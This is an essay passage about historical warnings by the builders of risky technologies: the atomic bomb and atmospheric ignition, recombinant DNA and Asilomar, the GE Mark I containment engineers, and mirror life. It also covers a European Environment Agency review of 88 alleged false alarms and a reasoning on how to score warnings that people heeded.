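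The committee's technical forecasts were very good. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. Wellerstein (2012) notes that the scientists thought trying to keep the bomb secret in peacetime would be futile. They had worked with British and French physicists and knew that their Soviet colleagues understood the basic facts. They were also somewhat lucky with the date, because they had not allowed for spies giving the Soviet Union a detailed design.

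The scientists who built the atomic bomb had less claim to know what governments would do with it than how it worked. *The Franck Report* said that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind did not know about. Four other leading builders, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, disagreed with the report's proposal to demonstrate the bomb before using it against Japan. They advised the government on June 16, 1945, that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems of atomic power.

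Franck's committee had little to gain from the protest. The project was secret, so members couldn't publish the protest or use it to raise money. Groves had already wanted to intern Szilard in 1942. The government bombed Hiroshima on August 6. An American plan for international control failed at the United Nations the following year, but inspectors later adopted something like the committee's proposal for "exact bookkeeping" on uranium. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found the problem of controlling bomb material still unresolved after sixty years.

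### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy. If fusion heated the surrounding air faster than the air lost heat, the reaction would spread around the planet.

Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to go to Michigan to discuss it with Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later said he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls that Teller was quickly convinced and then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who worked through it in detail.

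The calculation comes down to a ratio:

safety factor = energy the hot air loses ÷ energy it gains from fusion

In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated the ratio of energy lost through radiation to energy gained from nuclear reactions in the air. If the ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out. They deliberately chose assumptions that made ignition easier, but the ratio stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, which no bomb under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

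The builders of the atomic bomb responded well to the false alarm that it could ignite the air or sea. The person who raised the alarm helped refute it, and the question was narrow enough to answer with known physics. But the public had to trust the builders, because the calculation stayed classified until 1973. Time reported that Bethe told senators atomic bombs were "extremely unlikely" to ignite the air or sea.

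Experts' calculations can also be badly wrong. In 1954 American weapons scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with about two and a half times the force they expected. One form of lithium in the bomb contributed a great deal to the explosion, though they had assumed it would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An error that large in the calculations about igniting the atmosphere would have exceeded their safety margin of 1.6.

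### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object that if the bacteria escaped and survived in people, they might spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to move genes into bacteria and copy them there, which meant that many more laboratories could soon attempt similar experiments.

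Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off voluntarily on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter. The group wrote that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

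The signers were asking colleagues to delay experiments that they wanted to do themselves, in a field where coming second could mean losing credit for a discovery. Some critics suspected that they also wanted scientists to restrain themselves so that politicians would be less likely to step in. The signers did not address the use of the technique for weapons.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Several resisted any restriction until lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident. The meeting replaced the pause with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Researchers would do the riskiest work in sealed laboratories and use strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory security and a ban on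 some experiments.

The guidelines made some research harder. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because it had no suitable high-security laboratory at home. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months.

Researchers soon found evidence against the original fear. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and was very hard to turn into a dangerous germ. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so a stray animal gene was less likely to work in bacteria. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested the risk directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. Nearly all the mice escaped infection,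 although the virus itself infected them easily.

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1979 and exempted most experiments over the next few years. Laboratories have since made enormous numbers of recombinant bacteria, including those that produce most of the world's insulin, and nobody has traced an epidemic to them.

Watson regretted signing the letter. By 1977 he was arguing in *The New Republic* that the danger was imaginary and that the signers had frightened the public for nothing. By then Berg didn't think the experiments were very dangerous either, but he defended the pause for the rest of his life, partly because he thought it had won scientists the public's trust.

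The signers had expertise, gave up something they valued and were evidently sincere, yet the danger they feared turned out to be very small. They found this out unusually quickly because they had described particular experiments, and other scientists could run safer versions of them.

### The engineers who left General Electric

On February 2, 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from management jobs in General Electric's nuclear division in California. Later that month, they told a congressional committee that nuclear power was too dangerous to continue. They had decades of experience between them, and Bridenbaugh had led a review of the company's Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident.

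The Mark I is small and relatively cheap because it does not have to hold all the steam from a broken pipe. The steam rushes down into a doughnut-shaped tank of water and condenses. In 1975 engineers realised from tests for a newer design that the rush of air and steam would throw the water upwards with a force the original designers had not allowed for. Bridenbaugh wanted reactors of this type to shut down until their owners could show that the tanks would hold, but his managers did not agree.

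Press reports at the time linked all three men to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a movement near Stanford that combined religious teaching with personal growth. Its members were campaigning for Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear power in California, and the men resigned four months before the vote. Those links are good reason to think the engineers' friends influenced their decision and its timing. They don't explain the problem with the tanks, which General Electric's own tests had revealed. Government staff had doubts too. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, had recommended that it stop approving containments of this kind.

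The three gave up secure careers, but then set up a consultancy that advised critics of nuclear power and the makers of the film *The China Syndrome*. Voters rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. In the early 1980s regulators made owners strengthen the tanks, and in 1989 pressed American plants to fit tougher vents.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Fuel melted in three reactors, all of which had Mark I containments. Pressure built up quickly in the small structures, and workers struggled to open the vents without power. The containments leaked radioactive material and hydrogen, and the hydrogen exploded inside the reactor buildings.

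The Fukushima accident only partly confirmed the engineers' warnings, though newspapers were quick to call the engineers prophets. It showed that a Mark I containment could fail when the fuel melted, but nobody has shown that it failed in the way Bridenbaugh had feared, from water thrown about after a pipe broke. He told ABC News in 2011 that the flaw behind his resignation had since been dealt with, though he still considered the design somewhat more likely than others to lose containment.

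The engineers' broader claim about nuclear power has held up less well. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, while more than 2,000 people died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath. Coal has killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity. Like Edison, the engineers knew most about a particular piece of equipment, and they judged its faults more reliably than whether society should use the technology at all.

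### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA of right-handed ones. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise and break down germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might grow in people, animals and plants almost undetected. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and it could feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. If it escaped and spread, it might be impossible to remove. The group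 published about 300 pages of technical analysis with the warning, and thought a mirror cell was at least ten years away.

Adamala had been working towards such a cell and gave the project up. Some other signers had also pursued the idea or been enthusiastic about it, and the group included specialists in immunity, ecology and plant disease who had looked for reasons the danger might be exaggerated. By Goldman's standard, their agreement therefore counts for more than agreement among colleagues who merely shared a hope or a fear.

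In February 2025, a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference discussed mirror life, and scientists held further conferences that year on where research should stop. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism was still far off and that fear of it should not hold back research on the molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs. The signers also wanted that research to continue, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how close to a mirror organism scientists should be allowed to get.

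Researchers can't yet tell whether this warning was right. They can test whether immune cells detect individual mirror molecules, but they can't safely run a decisive experiment like the one Rowe and Martin ran with their mice, because it would require a living mirror bacterium.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

The closest thing to a rate for how such warnings turned out comes from the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The first volume, published in 2001, covered only hazards that people ignored for too long, such as asbestos. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The second volume added a chapter on needless regulation.

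For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. Most came from a few works, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which covered only scares that had attracted wide attention and had ended.

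They counted a case as a genuine false positive only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk was not real.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
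| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were food irradiation, a feared return of a corn disease in 1971, and swine flu in 1976. In the swine flu case, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain and one died. Three separate theories about flu cycles suggested that an epidemic was coming. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached about 40 million people, but the epidemic never arrived, and the vaccinations led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the committee hardly discussed the idea.

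The four false alarms make up under 5% of the 88 cases, but this doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, because a false warning counted only if regulators acted on it. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is therefore missing from the four. Of the cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real or false, 4 out of 32, or one in eight, were false. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false would raise this to 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is too high, because some of the eleven were not false, such as the alarm over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

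Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false positive also leans towards precaution, because it excludes any case where the evidence is unsettled, however thin the evidence of harm. They accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had challenged the classification when it first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

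The larger problem is that the list includes only warnings that a critic had called false alarms, so it leaves out warnings that everyone accepted and false alarms that everyone forgot. The review is better evidence that when critics list past scares, many of their examples turn out to be real risks or open questions. Sceptics who compare the fear of AI with a long list of earlier panics should check whether each one was a false alarm.

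The review covers health and environmental hazards because the agency wanted to know whether precaution in those fields leads to needless rules. Scientists can often measure evidence of such hazards in laboratory animals or in the medical records of thousands of people, but nobody can collect that kind of evidence about human extinction. The review also does not separate builders' warnings from other people's. Flu and corn disease have no builder, and other researchers and regulators, rather than the makers, worried about saccharin and irradiated food.

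### Scoring a warning that people heeded

If people take precautions and nothing bad happens, the danger may have been imaginary or the precautions may have worked. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and that precautions would prevent harm 90% of the time if it is. If the danger isn't real, there will be no harm either way. Seeing no harm should then lower the listener's estimate only slightly, to about 47%. Now suppose nobody takes precautions, and a real danger would have caused harm by now 90% of the time. Seeing no harm should then lower the estimate to about 9%.

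The fear of recombinant DNA is easier to judge than most because scientists dropped most of their precautions and continued the research for decades. The warning of nuclear war is much harder to judge. Treaties, fear of retaliation and luck may each have helped to prevent it, and there is no way to test what would have happened during the Cold War without them.

In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on January 1, 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Countries that prepared much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries also used software that engineers elsewhere had already repaired, so the comparison is imperfect.

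Warnings of extinction are even harder to check against history, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Calculations like Konopinski's are therefore better evidence about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere than the fact that none did in 1945.

The five cases below are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often such warnings are right. Even if they were a random sample and three of the five were judged correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They are not a random sample, because people remember warnings that came from famous scientists or preceded a disaster. Adding the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 would improve the builders' record, while adding the programmers who gave warnings in the 1990s might worsen it. The number of correct warnings also depends on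 whether each warning is counted as one claim or several, since someone can be right about a hazard and wrong about the remedy.

| Warning | What the warners knew | What they stood to gain or lose | What people did | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison on alternating current, 1887–1892 | How electricity behaves in wires and animals | A ban would have hurt his main rival | Buried wires and improved insulation, but did not ban it | The hazard was real, and engineers could control it |
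| Atomic scientists, 1939–1945 | The physics of the bomb, and what foreign physicists knew | No money; some risk to their position | Built the bomb, used it without a demonstration and failed to agree on early international control | They overestimated Germany, predicted the arms race well and have so far been wrong about nuclear war |
| Biologists on recombinant DNA, 1974 | The new technique, but little about how the bacteria would behave outside a laboratory | Delay to their own research; perhaps freedom from stricter laws | Paused, met at Asilomar, adopted guidelines and later relaxed them | The feared danger was very small |
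| General Electric engineers, 1976 | Flaws in a containment design | Lost secure jobs; later worked as consultants | Strengthened the tanks and kept the reactors running | The containment was weak, but Fukushima did not confirm the specific flaw or the case for ending nuclear power |
| Biologists on mirror life, 2024 | How to make mirror molecules, and how immune systems detect germs | Some gave up a line of research | Held conferences and called for a moratorium | Too early to tell |
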